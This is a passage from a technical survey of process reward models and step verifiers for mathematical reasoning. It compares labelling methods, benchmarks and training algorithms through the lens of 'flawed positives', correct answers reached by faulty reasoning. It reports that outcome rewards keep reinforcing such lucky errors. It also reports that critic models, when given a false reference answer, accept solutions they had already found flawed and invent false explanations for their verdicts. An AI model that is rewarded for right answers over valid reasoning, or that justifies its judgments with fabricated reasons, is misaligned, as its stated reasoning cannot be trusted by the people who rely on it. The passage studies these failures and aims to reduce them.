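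Monte Carlo labels fail here because they estimate how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from a given step, while a step verifier should judge whether the step is valid. Whether 3x = −15 follows from 3x − 4 = 11 does not depend on who continues the solution. Researchers call a model that predicts the chance of reaching the right answer a *value model*, and Zhang and colleagues argue that training a PRM on Monte Carlo labels in effect teaches it to be one.

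A hard label that marks a step "correct" if any of eight continuations reaches the right answer can be wrong for both flawed and sound steps. Suppose a step is wrong, but 20% of continuations still reach the right answer. At least one of eight will do so with probability 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the label will usually be "correct". Now suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations succeed. All eight will fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, and the label will then be "incorrect". Drawing more continuations would mislabel the sound step less often but the wrong step more often.

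Zhang and colleagues also tried stricter hard labels, which required more of the eight continuations to succeed. PRMs trained on these labels got steadily worse as the requirement rose. This suggests that labeling sound steps as wrong did more damage in their data than labeling wrong steps as sound, although the second mistake is the one that matters for flawed positives.

To compare sources of labels, they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each. The table gives each trained model's average F1 on ProcessBench and the two component rates of its F1 on OlympiadBench, one of the harder problem sets.

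| Source of labels | Training solutions | Average F1 | Errors located, OlympiadBench | Sound solutions accepted, OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 860,000 | 40.1 | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Judge model | 860,000 | 46.5 | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The Monte Carlo and judge labels cover the same solutions, so the difference between those two rows comes from the labels. The human labels cover different solutions, which may account for part of their advantage.

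On OlympiadBench, the PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected 59% of sound solutions and located only one error in eight. Labels that track problem difficulty would produce this pattern, because continuations from a sound step often fail on hard problems. On GSM8K, where continuations from a sound step usually succeed, the same PRM had the best F1 of the three PRMs, at 74.0. But the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's Monte Carlo labels accepted nearly all sound OlympiadBench solutions, so a PRM's strictness or leniency alone is not enough to tell whether its labels track difficulty.

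A more direct check is to sample continuations from each faulty step in flawed positives that human annotators have marked. If the PRM mainly misses errors whose continuations usually still reach the correct answer, and catches errors whose continuations usually don't, it has probably learned to predict success.

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, *consensus filtering*, compares the Monte Carlo labels with those of a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which checks each solution step by step. A solution stays in the training set only if the two methods agree on where the error is. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

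In a larger run, 1.5 million of 3 million solutions survived filtering. Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues attribute this partly to soft labels penalising sound steps for the difficulty of what follows. For example, a sound step gets 0.375 if three of eight attempts to finish the solution from it succeed.

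Consensus filtering would probably drop the |x| solution, because the Monte Carlo labels show no error while a competent judge finds one in step 1. Dropping the solution removes a misleading label but does not teach the PRM that step 1 is wrong. If the judge also misses the sign error, the two methods agree and the solution stays in the training set, labeled as sound.

The filter keeps a solution as an example of an error only if all eight continuations from the faulty step fail, which seldom happens when the right answer is still easy to reach after the error. The filtered data therefore contains few correctly labeled flawed positives. Even so, the two PRMs that Zhang and colleagues trained on such data, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 72B, located more errors in flawed positives than any other PRM they compared. The ability to find errors that lead to wrong answers evidently transfers, at least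 in part, to flawed positives.

Xie and colleagues correct labels instead of discarding solutions. A judge model reads each continuation that reached the right answer and checks whether a later step explicitly corrects the step under review. If it does, the continuation counts as a failure. This works for some errors but not for the one in the example:

- If the problem asked for x, only continuations that corrected the slip could reach 5. The judge would discount all of them, and step 1 would get the label "incorrect".
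- Because the problem asks for |x|, continuations that never notice the slip also reach 5. The judge has no reason to discount them, and the label stays "correct".

The judge's corrections raised agreement with human step labels from 66.5% to 69.3% with the model that Xie and colleagues used for sampling, so almost a third of the labels still differed from the human ones. To address these, they trained a PRM on the corrected labels and had it score its own training data. Wherever a score differed from the label by more than a threshold, they replaced the label with the score, and then they trained the PRM again. They lowered the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1 over three rounds.

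This second stage could correct the label in the |x| example. Most arithmetic slips lead to a wrong answer, so a PRM may learn from other problems to give a line like 3x = −15 a low score. If it scores step 1 at 0.4 against a label of 1, the difference exceeds 0.3 and the new label is 0.4. But the PRM could also overwrite correct labels with its own mistakes. Xie and colleagues argue that the first stage leaves little noise, so a strong disagreement is more likely to come from a bad label than from a bad prediction, but the 69.3% agreement casts doubt on this.

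With 128,000 training solutions, average F1 on ProcessBench nevertheless rose from 30.4 for ordinary Monte Carlo labels to 44.3 after the judge's corrections and 57.4 after the repeated relabelling. The final PRM still rejected nearly 40% of sound solutions on the two hardest problem sets. Xie and colleagues do not give separate results for flawed positives, so it is unclear how much of the gain extends to errors that leave the final answer correct.

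### Drift toward the final answer

PRMs can also come to depend on the final answer because of how developers choose which version to keep. They often use *Best-of-N*, a test in which the PRM picks one of N solutions to each problem and scores a point if the final answer is right. Rejecting a flawed positive can never gain a point on this test, and it loses one if the PRM then picks a solution with a wrong answer.

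Zhang and colleagues found that their three sources of labels ranked in the opposite order on Best-of-8 from ProcessBench, with Monte Carlo labels at 65.9%, the judge's at 65.3% and human labels at 64.9%. The order also reversed when they looked only at flawed positives. But differences of a point or less could be chance, and a simple majority vote among the eight answers scored 66.2%. It is safer to conclude that Best-of-8 hardly distinguishes PRMs whose F1 scores for finding errors differ by 16 points.

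*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result when comparing seven PRMs. The rank correlation between Best-of-8 accuracy and performance on its step-level benchmark was −0.05, so a PRM's rank on one measure barely predicts its rank on the other. Math-Shepherd-7B scored 47.0 on the step-level benchmark, below the 50.0 for random guessing, yet narrowly beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B in Best-of-8, 74.3% to 73.4%.

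One symptom is a low score on the final step. Zhang and colleagues found that four PRMs (both versions of EurusPRM, Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B) scored the final step lowest in more than 40% of responses. If every step were equally likely to score lowest, the final step of a seven-step solution would do so only 14% of the time. The two PRMs trained on filtered labels scored the final step lowest much less often than the other four.

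A developer can rule out real mistakes in the final step as the cause by repeating the count only on sound solutions, where no step deserves a low score. If the lowest score still falls mostly on the final step, the PRM probably gives extra weight to the answer.

The best way to combine a PRM's step scores can also indicate what it has learned to predict. Suppose that at each of four steps, a value model predicts a 90% chance of reaching the right answer. These are four forecasts of the same event, so the chance is still 90%, but multiplying the scores gives 66%. The last forecast is the best one to use because it takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that PRMs trained on Monte Carlo labels selected better with the last score than with the product or the minimum, while PRMs trained on labels from people or a judge selected worse with the last score. A PRM that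 works best with its last score is therefore likely to be predicting whether the final answer will be correct.

Zhang and colleagues blame the drift on developers optimising PRMs for Best-of-N, but they did not test this separately from the effect of the labels. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B was trained on Monte Carlo labels, and the EurusPRM models derive their step scores from a model trained on labels for whole responses. These PRMs could have learned to base their scores on the final answer even if developers had never used Best-of-N to choose between versions.

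A developer who keeps choosing verifier versions by Best-of-N is unlikely to notice the drift, whatever started it. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a step-level test such as ProcessBench. On that test, separate results for flawed positives and sound solutions are a better guide than the pooled score.

### Too few wrong steps in the training data

Even accurate labels can make a PRM lenient if most of them are positive. Agrawal and colleagues report that 73.1% of the steps in PRM800K are correct, even though most of its solutions end in wrong answers. A solution that goes wrong usually begins with several sound steps, each of which counts as a positive example. A PRM that accepted every step would agree with 73% of the labels.

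PRMs are usually trained with *cross-entropy*, a loss that compares each step's score with its label. When a PRM cannot distinguish right steps from similar wrong ones, it minimises this loss by giving them all a score near the share that are right. If most of the labels are positive, that score is high, so a plausible wrong step passes.

Many PRMs are lenient in this way. Song and colleagues found that ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of the correct steps in their benchmark but flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o, prompted as a critic, was more balanced, accepting 82.9% of the correct steps and flagging 58.2% of the wrong ones.

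The balance of labels cannot be the whole explanation, because some PRMs are too strict rather than too lenient. EurusPRM-Stage2 rejected almost two thirds of the sound MATH solutions in ProcessBench. The proportions in PRM800K also do not directly explain the leniency of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the main PRM that Agrawal and colleagues set out to correct, because it was trained on consensus-filtered labels.

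Their method, PRISM, trains on pairs of possible next steps, one right and one wrong, that follow the same partial solution. If r₊ is the PRM's score for the right step and r₋ its score for the wrong one, the loss is

−log σ(r₊ − r₋),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the right step's lead grows, and every pair contains one right step and one wrong one, so the training data is balanced.

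Two pairs of scores from the paper show how this differs from cross-entropy. The losses are calculated from the formulas.

| Right step | Wrong step | Order | Cross-entropy loss | PRISM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.80 | Correct | 1.77 | 0.67 |
| 0.40 | 0.45 | Reversed | 1.51 | 0.72 |

Cross-entropy penalises the correctly ordered pair more, because 0.80 is a very bad score for a wrong step. PRISM's loss penalises the reversed pair more, which makes it better for choosing between two steps. But a developer who wants to accept or reject a single solution needs the wrong step to score below a threshold, and 0.80 would pass most thresholds. PRISM's loss depends only on the difference between the scores, not their level, so the developer should choose a new threshold after training.

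PRM800K yielded about 26,000 pairs. To get more without paying for new labels, Agrawal and colleagues used later steps from the same solution as wrong next steps, which brought the total to about 220,000. In a sound solution to the |x| problem, the right step after step 0 is "3x = 15", and a wrong one would be "Therefore |x| = 5". That statement is true, but nothing written so far supports it. Such pairs could teach a PRM to reject the unexplained jumps that Mang and colleagues found in flawed positives. They could also make it reject terse solutions that skip only routine work.

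Training starts with pairs the PRM already separates easily and moves on to closer ones. Agrawal and colleagues discard pairs where the PRM scores the wrong step higher, because learning from them is unstable. This leaves out the cases where the PRM is most mistaken, which may include some of the errors a developer most wants it to learn.

The table gives the results on PRMBench, the benchmark from Song and colleagues, for individual steps.

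| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Missed errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| 12,000 pairs, easy ones first | 60.6% | 7.2% |
| 132,000 pairs' worth of steps, cross-entropy | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| 132,000 pairs, easy ones first (PRISM) | 47.1% | 12.7% |

The extra data did little to improve cross-entropy training, so the pairwise loss matters. Ordering the pairs made almost no difference in the smaller run. PRISM's false alarms tripled, which Agrawal and colleagues accept because they expect missed errors to do more harm when a PRM guides selection or training. They also report a better trade-off between false alarms and missed errors across a range of thresholds, which suggests that PRISM did more on this benchmark than make the PRM stricter.

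However, PRMBench's errors are artificial. Song and colleagues had GPT-4o insert them into correct solutions from PRM800K, and they may be easier or harder to notice than the mistakes a model makes when solving a problem itself. About 24% of the cases test for redundant or circular steps. A redundant step can be true, and most annotators of flawed positives would accept it, but a PRM that does so is marked as missing an error. PRISM's training pairs also come from PRM800K, so the retrained PRM may have an advantage on problems that were in its training data.

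On ProcessBench, where models made the errors naturally, the improvement almost disappears. These are the results before training and after three rounds:

| Problem set | Errors located | Sound solutions accepted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.0% → 73.4% | 96.4% → 93.8% | 81.8 → 82.4 |
| MATH | 67.0% → 72.6% | 91.1% → 82.0% | 77.2 → 77.0 |
| OlympiadBench | 54.6% → 58.5% | 85.5% → 72.6% | 66.7 → 64.8 |
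| Omni-MATH | 54.8% → 57.8% | 83.4% → 72.6% | 66.1 → 64.8 |

(The paper prints the last two Omni-MATH columns under each other's headings, as the F1 formula reveals.)

The retrained PRM located more errors on every problem set, but it also raised more false alarms. On OlympiadBench, it found 4 points more errors, while the share of sound solutions it rejected rose from 14.5% to 27.4%. When flawed positives are rare, reviewers would have to read many more sound solutions. A developer considering PRISM should first check whether a higher threshold on the original PRM gives the same result.

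A shortage of flawed positives in the training data may matter more than a shortage of wrong steps in general. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) studied answers and explanations that school students gave to mathematics questions on an online platform. Expert raters labelled the responses, and only 2% combined a right answer with flawed reasoning. Two small models trained on this data caught at least 98% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers but fewer than 58% of those behind right ones. With so few counterexamples, the models could do well in training by treating a right answer as proof of understanding.

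### Knowing that the answer is right

Gemini 3 Flash, a large language model with no special training for this task, showed a smaller version of the same gap. Imran and Bulathwela found that on the student responses it caught 90.6% of the misconceptions behind wrong answers and 83.6% of those behind right ones. Only 61 responses had right answers, so the true rate for that group could be anywhere from 72% to 91%. They then tested it on solutions written by language models, 200 flawed positives from PRM800K and 200 matched solutions with wrong answers. It detected errors in 83% of the flawed positives and 93.5% of the matched solutions, a gap too large to be chance.

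The prompt warned the model about right answers reached through flawed reasoning, but the warning did not remove the problem. A larger reasoning budget did not help either. With it, Gemini's average accuracy across the three types of response fell slightly, from 87.6% to 86.2%.

Two of the 15 questions accounted for 71% of the students' flawed positives, because a common mistake happened to give the right answer. In one, students had to calculate (−8) − (−5). A student who subtracts 5 from 8 and then adds a minus sign because the numbers are negative gets −3, which is correct. The same rule fails on (−5) − (−8). Imran and Bulathwela advise question writers to try known mistakes on the chosen numbers and change the numbers if the mistakes give the right answer. Developers who write their own training problems can do the same, which would also improve their Monte Carlo labels. For example,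 if the |x| problem asked for x, the sign error alone would no longer lead to the right answer.

These comparisons involve different errors in each group, so the errors behind right answers might be harder to find. Yeadon and colleagues instead had eight models judge the same 237 physics solutions, first without the reference answer and then with it. The prompt that included the reference answer described it as correct and warned that a right answer can follow from a false step.

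When the models knew the answer, their average *balanced accuracy*, the mean of the detection rate and the share of sound solutions accepted, rose from 63.7% to 79.6%. But detection improved only on solutions with wrong answers, where it rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 flawed positives, it fell from about 52% to 44%. That sample is too small to establish a real decline (the 95% interval for the change is −19.6 to +3.0 points), but there is no sign of an improvement.

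A program that compared only the final answers would score 88.8% on the same solutions, well above the eight models' average, even though it would miss all 24 flawed positives.

Yeadon and colleagues tested how strongly the reference answer affects the verdict by giving seven of the models false reference answers. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told the models that each wrong answer was correct. Although the steps had not changed, the models flagged these solutions 66 points less often than with the true reference answer, and 39 points less often than with no reference answer.

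The false reference answers led the models to accept solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a model had identified the exact first error when it had no reference answer. Given the true answer, it accepted the solution in 2 of these cases (1%). Given the false answer that matched the solution, it accepted 98 (55%). The solutions were the same each time, so the gap can't be due to some errors being harder to find than others.

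The effect also worked in reverse. When the models received a false reference answer that contradicted a sound solution, they flagged the solution 58 percentage points more often. In 83% of the new flags, they marked a step before the conclusion as wrong, giving a false explanation for why the answers differed. A plausible explanation from a critic is therefore weak evidence that the critic found the error by checking the steps.

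Stronger models were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the wrong-answer solutions when it had no reference answer, but 19% when it was given a false reference answer that matched the solution's. A verifier that relies on a trusted answer adds little to an answer checker on flawed positives, although relying on it is partly reasonable because solutions with right answers are less likely to contain errors.

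The simplest remedy is to withhold the reference answer from the critic and check the final answer with a separate program. The solution passes only if the critic finds no error and the answer matches. The critic should not revise its verdict after seeing the answer. When Yeadon and colleagues let models revise their verdicts this way, the models withdrew many false alarms on sound solutions, but they also withdrew correct flags on flawed positives. Compared with asking the models to reconsider, revealing the answer increased withdrawals by 41 points on sound solutions and 19 points on flawed positives.

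A critic that is not given the reference answer can still see the solution's final answer, and a capable critic may also solve the problem itself and find that the answers match. Yeadon and colleagues showed the models one step at a time, with later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 63.7% to 61.4%, and the models located fewer errors. This leaves open whether hiding the conclusion helps, because the models also lost useful context and had a new chance to raise a false alarm at every step.

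Developers can run the false-answer test on their own critics without collecting new solutions. If changing only the reference answer often changes the verdict, the critic is relying on that answer. The results above come from physics and eight chosen models, so the size of the effect may differ in mathematics.

### Training a detector on flawed positives

Ding and colleagues address both the shortage of flawed positives and verifiers' tendency to accept flawed reasoning when the final answer is right. They trained their detector, a 4-billion-parameter critic called FAPO-GenRM-4B, only on solutions with right answers. Its prompt includes the reference answer, but every training solution matches it, so comparing answers cannot help the detector tell flawed solutions from sound ones.

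The training set, FAPO-Critic-85K, is named for its size. Llama and Qwen models of various sizes answered questions from DAPO-Math, and only solutions with correct final answers were kept. Qwen3-32B then read each solution three times to look for the first error. A solution stayed in the set only if all three readings gave the same result, including the same step for any error.

They then trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The detector's reward starts at 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. If the solution is flawed and the detector flags it, they subtract

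|predicted step − true step| / number of steps.

The |x| example has four steps and its first error is in step 1. If the detector names step 2, its verdict is correct but it is one step away, so its reward is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The other possible replies earn the following rewards:

| Detector's reply | Verdict | Distance penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in step 1 | Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Error in step 0 or 2 | Correct | 1/4 | 0.75 |
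| Error in step 3 | Correct | 2/4 | 0.5 |
| No error | Incorrect | None | −1 |

Ding and colleagues added the penalty because rewarding the verdict alone would reinforce lucky guesses. Grading by distance also tolerates slightly inaccurate labels. If the label is one step away from the true error, a detector that finds the true error still gets most of the reward.

However, the penalty for guessing the error's location is mild. Suppose the detector correctly judges a solution flawed but cannot locate the error, so that every step is equally likely. If it names a step near the middle, it will be off by about a quarter of the solution's length on average and receive a reward of about 0.75. Finding the exact step adds 0.25, whereas getting the verdict right instead of wrong adds between 1 and 2. Ding and colleagues intended the verdict to dominate early in training and the location to matter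 more once most verdicts are right. A developer who needs exact locations, for example to reward the steps before an error, might want a larger penalty.

The reward is also −1 for both a missed error and a false alarm, which discourages the detector from flagging too much. On FlawedPositiveBench, training cut the false-alarm rate to about a third of the starting model's, although the detector caught somewhat fewer flawed positives. Its F1 of 89.4% was slightly higher than that of Qwen3-32B, the model that labelled its training data.

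The labels still limit what the detector can learn. In consensus filtering, the judge and the Monte Carlo labels tend to make different mistakes, so a label they agree on is more likely to be right. Three readings by the same model are likely to miss the same errors. If Qwen3-32B overlooks the sign error in the |x| example every time, the solution is labeled sound in the training set, and the detector gets a reward of −1 for correctly flagging it. Before training on such labels, a developer should have people check a sample of the solutions that passed all three readings.

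## What training does when flawed solutions are rewarded

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so a correct answer reached through flawed reasoning receives the same reward as a sound solution. The effect on the policy depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, and researchers disagree about the result. Some find that flawed reasoning persists while accuracy rises, while others argue that outcome rewards improve the reasoning even though nobody checks it.

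### One group of eight rollouts

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) is a standard algorithm for training with outcome rewards. The policy writes a group of rollouts for each problem, and GRPO compares each rollout with the rest of its group to get an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

An update makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so in the |x| example the line 3x = −15 gets as much credit as the correct steps around it.

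For example, in a group with 3 sound solutions, 2 flawed positives and 3 wrong answers, five rollouts receive +1 and three receive −1, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.97. Each solution with a right answer, sound or flawed, gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.97, or +0.77. Each wrong answer gets −1.29.

Now suppose a step verifier reads the right answers, and every rollout it flags receives −1, like a wrong answer. The advantages depend on how many of the two flaws it catches:

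| Flaws caught | Sound | Flawed, missed | Flawed, caught | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 2 | +0.77 | +0.77 | – | −1.29 |
| 1 of 2 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 of 2 | +1.29 | – | −0.77 | −0.77 |

A verifier that misses both flaws changes nothing, but one that catches only one of them raises the other flawed solution's advantage from 0.77 to 1.00, because the group's mean reward falls. If a verifier reliably catches arithmetic slips but not unexplained jumps, training will reward the jumps more strongly than before.

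When the reward depends only on the final answer, all rollouts that reach the right answer have the same advantage. If we simplify by assuming that each update therefore changes their probabilities by the same factor, the sound and flawed solutions among them stay in the ratio 3 to 2 while wrong answers disappear.

| Stage | Sound | Flawed positive | Wrong | Flawed share of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
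| Start | 37.5% | 25% | 37.5% | 40% |
| Later | 48% | 32% | 20% | 40% |
| End | 60% | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Verified accuracy rises from 37.5% to 60%, so training has helped. But flawed positives have also become more common, and training can't remove them. Once all eight rollouts in a group have the right answer, their rewards are equal and GRPO has no differences to learn from, so many implementations drop such groups.

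Real training can differ from this calculation in either direction, because an update on one problem also changes how the policy solves others. Most of the dispute is about the size and direction of that effect.

### Choosing among many samples

Missed errors also limit what a developer can gain by sampling many solutions and letting a verifier choose one. Agrawal and colleagues prove a limit for a verifier that only accepts or rejects. Let *p* be the share of sampled solutions that are sound and *a* the share of the others that the verifier wrongly accepts. If it never rejects a sound solution, then with many samples the chance that the selected solution is sound approaches

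p / (p + (1 − p)a).

The formula follows from counting the solutions the verifier accepts, which are all of the sound ones and a fraction *a* of the rest. The verifier can't rank the accepted solutions, so the choice among them is random. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that the verifier accepts at least one, but doesn't change the expected share of accepted solutions that are sound.

In the group of eight, an answer checker can first discard the three solutions with wrong answers. Of the five that remain, 60% are sound (p = 0.6). A verifier that misses every flaw then selects a sound solution 60% of the time. The rate rises to 75% if the verifier misses half of the flaws and 94% if it misses a tenth. On a harder problem where only 10% of right answers have sound reasoning, a verifier that misses a tenth of the flaws selects a sound solution only 53% of the time.

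The theorem assumes independent samples and binary verdicts. A PRM gives graded scores, and a developer usually picks the highest-scoring solution. The result then depends on which solutions score highest, and drawing more samples also raises the chance of including a flawed solution that the PRM overrates.

Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missed errors cap performance while false alarms only slow the search. The claim about false alarms holds only if the verifier misses no errors. With p = 0.6 and a = 0.5, rejecting a fifth of the sound solutions lowers the limit from 75% to 71%, because sound solutions then make up a smaller share of those accepted.

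The limit applies to one round of selection. Some training methods repeat the selection, training the policy on the accepted solutions and then sampling again. Suppose 60% of the initial solutions are sound and the policy reproduces the accepted mix exactly after each round. If the verifier misses a random half of the flawed solutions each time, the sound share rises to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. But if it always catches one kind of flaw and always misses another equally common kind, the share reaches 75% after one round and stays there. A developer therefore needs to know which errors a verifier misses as well as how many.

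### Flawed solutions during training

In 2022, Uesato and colleagues made an early comparison of process and outcome feedback, using a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. They trained one version to imitate the dataset's human-written solutions, which counts as process feedback. They trained another on outcomes by *expert iteration*, repeatedly having it write 96 solutions to each problem and training it on those with the right answer. A third version used both methods in turn. Human raters then checked 200 solutions with right answers from each version for major mistakes.

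| Training | Wrong answers | Flawed share of right answers | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| Outcome feedback | 23.5% | 19.8% | 7.9–31.7% |
| Imitation, then outcome feedback | 20.2% | 12.1% | 4.6–19.6% |

The low end of each range counts a solution as flawed only if both raters found a mistake, and the high end counts it if either did. In one flawed solution, the model had to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still reached the right answer, 12.

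The first two versions gave almost equally many wrong answers, but the one trained on outcomes had more flawed reasoning behind its right answers. Outcome feedback may have made the reasoning worse, or imitation may have improved it while outcome feedback had no effect. Uesato and colleagues give no flawed share for the original model, so we can't tell which. The first and third rows, however, compare a model before and after outcome feedback. The flawed share hardly changed, and verified accuracy rose slightly, from 68.8% to 70.1%.

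They also tried letting an ORM choose the training solutions instead of the answer checker. The share of correct answers reached through flawed reasoning fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. An ORM selected the final solutions in both cases. They attribute the drop to the ORM's ability to recognise correct steps.

Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-Math using reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, and used Qwen3-32B to judge the reasoning behind its correct answers. Accuracy rose steadily, while the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%, much as in the simplified calculation. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain a figure that high, because at the error rates it showed on FlawedPositiveBench, a measured 30% corresponds to a true share of about 27%.

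The share of flawed positives could stay at 30% even if the policy's reasoning improved on every problem. As the policy improves, it starts to answer harder problems correctly, and its first correct answers to those problems are often flawed, which could offset the improvement in the overall share. Another result from Ding and colleagues makes this plausible. They grouped problems by how often a model answered them correctly, and found that flawed positives were common on problems the model seldom got right and much rarer on those it usually got right. They treat these groups as stages of learning, but the groups contain different problems, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to one problem over time.

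They conclude that flawed positives help early in training and hinder it later. They base this on a second run in which flawed positives received the same reward as wrong answers, and gains on AIME 2024 came more gradually at first but were larger in the end. Flawed solutions might help early because they may contain many useful steps. If a group contains 2 flawed positives, 6 wrong answers and no sound solutions, an outcome reward gives the flawed ones an advantage of +1.73, whereas a perfect verifier would give all eight the same reward and the policy would learn nothing from the group. The trial was preliminary and used a single policy.

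The plateau in verified pass@N that Mang and colleagues found also came from a model trained on outcomes. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps with PPO, an older relative of GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They mainly compared this model with one trained on a different reward, not with the base model, so the plateau shows that many problems still had no sound solution after outcome training, but not that the training caused this. The base model might have levelled off even lower.

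### The case for outcome rewards

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that outcome rewards improve reasoning. They set out to explain a finding that Yue and colleagues had reported earlier that year. Trained models beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models often catch up or overtake them when given enough attempts. Yue and colleagues inferred that training only makes the model more likely to use solutions it could already write. Wen and colleagues reply that pass@K (the same measure as pass@N) gives the base model credit for correct answers reached by luck.

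Their theorem compares sound and unsound reasoning under GRPO. Let *c* be the share of rollouts with sound reasoning, *s* the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, *u* the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are

- sound reasoning: (1 − c)(s − u)/σ
- unsound reasoning: −c(s − u)/σ

If s is greater than u, the first is positive and the second negative, so training should make sound reasoning more common. Wen and colleagues call the assumption that s is greater than u *logical coherence*. They concede that it can fail when a model has a mistaken habit that happens to produce right answers, and that training could then reinforce the habit.

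The theorem is consistent with the worked example, where c is 3/8, s is 1, and u is 2/5 because 2 of the 5 unsound rollouts have the right answer. The formulas give +0.77 for sound reasoning and −0.46 for unsound reasoning. But the −0.46 averages two flawed positives at +0.77 and three wrong answers at −1.29. Unsound reasoning becomes less common because wrong answers become less common, even though training still rewards the flawed positives.

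Wen and colleagues expect u to fall during training, which would keep sound reasoning ahead, but the theorem doesn't prove this. In the simplified calculation, u rises from 40% to 100% because flawed positives are the only unsound solutions left, and logical coherence then no longer holds. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the flawed share of right answers falls.

Their main experiment compares Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on outcomes. They use *CoT-Pass@K*, which is the same metric as verified pass@N. An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, checked each solution three times, and they report results for solutions that passed at least one check, at least two, or all three.

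On AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the trained model outperformed the base model at every K up to 1,024. The gap was especially clear on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the base model's training data was collected. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, because the base model could solve most of their problems soundly within a few attempts. The trained model did no better than the base model on Minerva, which includes many physics problems and answers in forms absent from the training data.

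In one of the paper's examples, the base model gets credit on ordinary pass@K for a solution with wrong intermediate counts. An AIME problem asks for the probability that someone can rotate a randomly coloured octagon so that every blue corner lands where a red one was. The base model counted 20, 40 and 46 suitable colourings with two, three and four blue corners. The correct counts are 28, 56 and 22, which have the same total, so the final answer was right.

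Any flawed solutions the judge accepts would mostly help the base model, because missed errors add up over many samples. The trained model leads despite any such errors, which makes its lead more convincing. But the judge could favor the trained model by rejecting valid but brief solutions. The judge's prompt lists missing steps as errors, and outcome training tends to make solutions longer, so some of the gap may reflect how fully each model writes out its work.

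Three checks by one model help less than three checks with independent mistakes would, because the model is likely to overlook the same error each time. Wen and colleagues also inspected difficult cases by hand and report that at least one of the three rules classified each case correctly. This is a weak test because whenever the checks disagree, the strictest rule rejects the solution and the most lenient accepts it, so one of them must be right.

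Their second experiment is more relevant to the flawed share. They trained Qwen2.5-32B themselves on DAPO-Math and measured, for each question, the fraction of correct answers that had correct reasoning. The average rose steadily from the first steps, both on questions the base model could sometimes answer and on those it had failed in all 64 attempts. Separating the two groups makes it less likely that a changing mix of problems explains the trend. But progress was slow. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of its responses still contained flawed reasoning.

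This conflicts with the constant 30% that Ding and colleagues found on the same training set. Both the policies and the judges differ in size and earlier training, and either difference could explain the conflict. Each group followed essentially one run. Neither had people label a random sample of solutions from the start and end of training, which would have shown whether the judge became more or less lenient as the policy's writing changed.

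### When a right answer favours the right step

Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, offer a theory that could accommodate both results. They model a policy as choosing one of several fixed skills at each step, and they train it only on rollouts with right answers. The effect of training on a given choice depends on a ratio:

chance of a right answer if the policy makes this choice / chance if it makes another

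Training reinforces the choice if the ratio is above 1 and suppresses it if the ratio is below 1. When every correct step has a clear advantage, the policy learns the whole correct sequence, and the number of updates needed grows with the square of the sequence's length.

In the |x| example, writing 3x = 15 and writing 3x = −15 lead to the right answer equally often, so the ratio is 1 and training on that problem favours neither. On a problem that asks for x itself, the sign error leads to a wrong answer, so training suppresses it. If the policy handles the two problems in a similar way, training on the second will also correct the error on the first. The best reason to expect outcome rewards to reduce flawed positives is that valid steps work on many more problems than a lucky mistake usually does.

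That advantage can be absent when the policy starts out poor. Barzilai and colleagues construct a case where the prompt is 1 or 2, equally often, and the policy writes two more digits. Writing 1 both times is always right. Writing 2 both times is right only when the prompt is 1, and mixing the digits is always wrong. Suppose the policy writes 1 with probability 0.25 for each digit. If its first digit is 1, it succeeds 25% of the time, because the second must also be 1. If its first digit is 2, it succeeds when the second is 2 and the prompt is 1, which happens 37.5% of the time. Training therefore favours 2 and settles on a method that is right half the time. The policy learns the correct method only if its initial probability of writing 1 is above one third.

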